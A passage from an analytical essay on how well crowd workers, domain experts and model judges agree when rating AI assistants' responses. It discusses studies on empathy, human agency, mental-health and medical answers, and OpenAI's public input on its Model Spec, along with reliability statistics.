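Raters who compared these replies in pairs would match the experts every time. The study therefore doesn't show that pairwise choices would fail equally.

It also does not show that they would succeed, because some of the disagreement was about what remarks meant. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowd raters, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding. People who read a remark in opposite ways would probably also choose differently between two remarks.

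The crowd also had less help than the model, which received a description of the ideas behind the frameworks and three examples with experts' scores. Most of the crowd's scores came from earlier studies, one of which used one rater per conversation and another of which used two. Kumar and colleagues argue that neither training nor averaging closes the gap. But their evidence on training comes from a dataset whose raters had at most an hour of training, and in the dataset they collected themselves, the median conversation had three crowd raters. Averaging so few scores leaves a lot of random error, although adding raters wouldn't correct the crowd's tendency to score generously.

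For judging whether a reply makes someone feel understood, that person's own rating seems a better standard than an expert's. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems rated how the responses made them feel. On six of nine criteria, the crowd's scores were closer to these ratings than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers warn that politeness may have raised both the recipients' ratings and the crowd's, and so inflated the agreement between them.

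### One worker against an average

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. For example, an assistant should ask when a request lacks crucial information, and shouldn't make a major life decision for the user. A model judge, o3, starts each response at 10 points and deducts some for each listed fault.

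The researchers also asked 468 crowd workers to assess 900 of the responses, with about 5.2 assessments for each. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average, but only 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others.

No expert scored the responses, so these figures don't show that o3 was nearly twice as accurate as the crowd. They measure agreement with the workers' average, and a judge can agree with that average by sharing the workers' mistakes. The comparison is also between a consistent program and one person's noisy score. When the researchers reworded the introduction to the rubric, o3's scores agreed with one another at 0.911.

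A fairer comparison is between o3 and a second group of workers. If one worker's reliability is $r$, the general Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ workers:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If we treat the alphas as correlations, which is only approximately right, 0.320 implies an $r$ of about 0.20. The average of 5.2 workers then has a reliability of about 0.57, which is also the expected agreement between the averages of two separate groups of that size. This is almost the same as o3's 0.583, so o3 predicted the crowd's average about as well as another five workers would have.

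Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers are not a source of truth on these behaviours. When they inspected disagreements, they tended to side with o3, but they designed the benchmark and may read its criteria as o3 does. They suggest recruiting specialists, such as teachers to judge whether a response encourages learning.

### Lay people and specialists

Specialists and lay people sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers to mental-health questions, some written by licensed therapists and some by models. The models' answers received higher ratings on every quality. Participants could tell whether a therapist or a model had written an answer somewhat better than chance, but even those who guessed correctly rated the models' answers higher. The paper cites earlier findings that fluent writing can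 affect ratings more than accuracy does. If fluency also affects therapists' ratings, the two groups could agree closely without either having judged the advice itself.

Specialists may instead see a difference that lay people miss. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) asked people to choose between two versions of survey statements about political trust. The 238 lay participants had no strong preference, but most of the 13 experts chose the same version for all three statements and rated it as more specific. More lay votes would only confirm that lay people see little difference. But 13 experts is a small sample, and the lay participants' view matters too, because people like them would answer the survey.

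Medical studies often ask experts and lay people different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people read three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The lay people scored how easy each answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed. This design can't show which group judges better, but dividing the questions this way is mostly sensible. It is less clear that lay people should rate trustworthiness, because Shekar and colleagues' participants trusted low-accuracy answers about as much as doctors' answers.

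Expertise also depends on the question. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators compared long research reports on randomly assigned questions, on questions close to their own fields, and on questions they had written themselves. People who write a question know what a complete answer should contain, but even a specialist in a neighbouring field may not. However, the annotators gave an overall preference on the random questions and judged separate qualities on the others, so expertise is only one possible explanation for any difference in the results.

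### Public rankings and OpenAI's Model Spec

Some qualities have no obvious experts, such as how far an assistant should go in criticising a user's political views. Companies set their own rules for such cases, and OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal response may be subjective. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

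The 80% figure measures the public's agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, whose wording can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. That training could have raised agreement with the public regardless of the document's content.

OpenAI adopted only some of the changes that the public's answers suggested, partly because participants judged single responses without considering effects such as mass political manipulation. Ranking single responses can't reveal harms that arise only when millions of people receive similar ones.

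The same participants also helped to write rubrics in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They rated criteria for each prompt from -10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. Some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers used language models and human review to reduce each list to about four popular, compatible criteria.

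In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, participants chose the response with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed more often with the crowd's averaged ranking, on about 76% of pairs, partly because averaging removes some of the random error in individual choices. These rubrics supply the reasons that a ranking lacks, but Hitzig and colleagues point out that the short versions favour the dominant views among the participants.

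### Which differences could explain the results

The main studies differ in almost every respect that matters.

| Study | Format | What raters needed | Standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gienapp and colleagues | Choice between two | Attentive reading | Other workers | Alpha 0.19, or 0.41 without the weakest workers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Scores on scales of 3 to 7 points | Understanding of experts' criteria | Three experts | Median kappa 0.33 |
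| Sturgeon and colleagues | Scores for single responses | Understanding of a rubric | Average of the other workers | Alpha 0.320 |
| OpenAI | Ranking of four | Their own preferences | A model applying the Model Spec | About 80% |

The studies seem to conflict over model judges largely because they used different standards. Crowds and models disagreed both in the study on retrieved documents and in Kumar and colleagues' study, where the median kappa between them was only 0.30. One team treated the crowd as correct and faulted the model, while the other treated experts as correct and faulted the crowd.

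The rating format probably explains part of the crowd's poor result on empathy, since generous raters can score everything higher than the experts do, which isn't possible when choosing between two items. Format is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the crowd and the experts also interpreted the same remarks in opposite ways. Pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee close agreement. Individual workers in the retrieval study had a raw alpha of 0.19, about the same as the 0.20 estimated for single workers in *HumanAgencyBench*, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

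The knowledge required is another plausible cause. Workers could see whether an answer covered more aspects of a topic, but they had to learn what a framework meant by "exploration" before they could score it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat *JudgmentBench*'s test of both formats with a crowd as well as experts, giving everyone the same instructions and examples.

### What crowds are still for

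A model judge is cheaper than a crowd, at less than half a cent per judgement from GPT-4o compared with about $0.06 from a worker in the retrieval study. If the model also agrees better with experts, a crowd adds little on that quality. This has to be checked for each task, because the same model that agreed well with experts on practical advice (0.74) did poorly on dismissive remarks (0.17). *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) had three experts from each of four communities judge 50 examples, and found that a model judge matched the expert majority about 78% of the time before relying on it elsewhere.

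Checking a model judge against a crowd is cheaper but less informative. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta et al., 2026) compared its judge with the majority of online workers on 50 pairs of responses. The two agreed on 75.5% of comparisons for helpfulness and 81.6% for harmlessness. With so few comparisons, the helpfulness figure could easily be anywhere from 63% to 88%. The harmlessness figure is hard to interpret because the judge called more than 90% of harmlessness comparisons ties in the study's first tests. If the workers also called most pairs ties, the two could agree 80% of the time without agreeing on which responses were harmful. Their agreement also offers no protection against a wrong dose if neither the workers nor the judge can recognise one.

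Crowds are more useful for judging qualities that depend on how readers react. A physician can say whether an answer is correct, but not whether a worried parent will understand it. A sample of parents can judge that better than a physician or a model. General crowd workers are a reasonable substitute only if they react as parents do, which is worth testing on a small sample.

Crowd workers can reveal faults in a model judge, such as a preference for its own style, as long as they work independently of it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task. A company that shows workers the model's verdict and then counts how often they agree will therefore overestimate how good the model is.

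Finally, people may want a say in how AI systems behave even if a model could predict their answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A model that predicts public preferences saves money but doesn't give anyone a chance to object. For the same reason, a survey of public values needs participants from the groups the rules will affect, whereas a crowd that only checks whether an answer is easy to follow can be much less representative.
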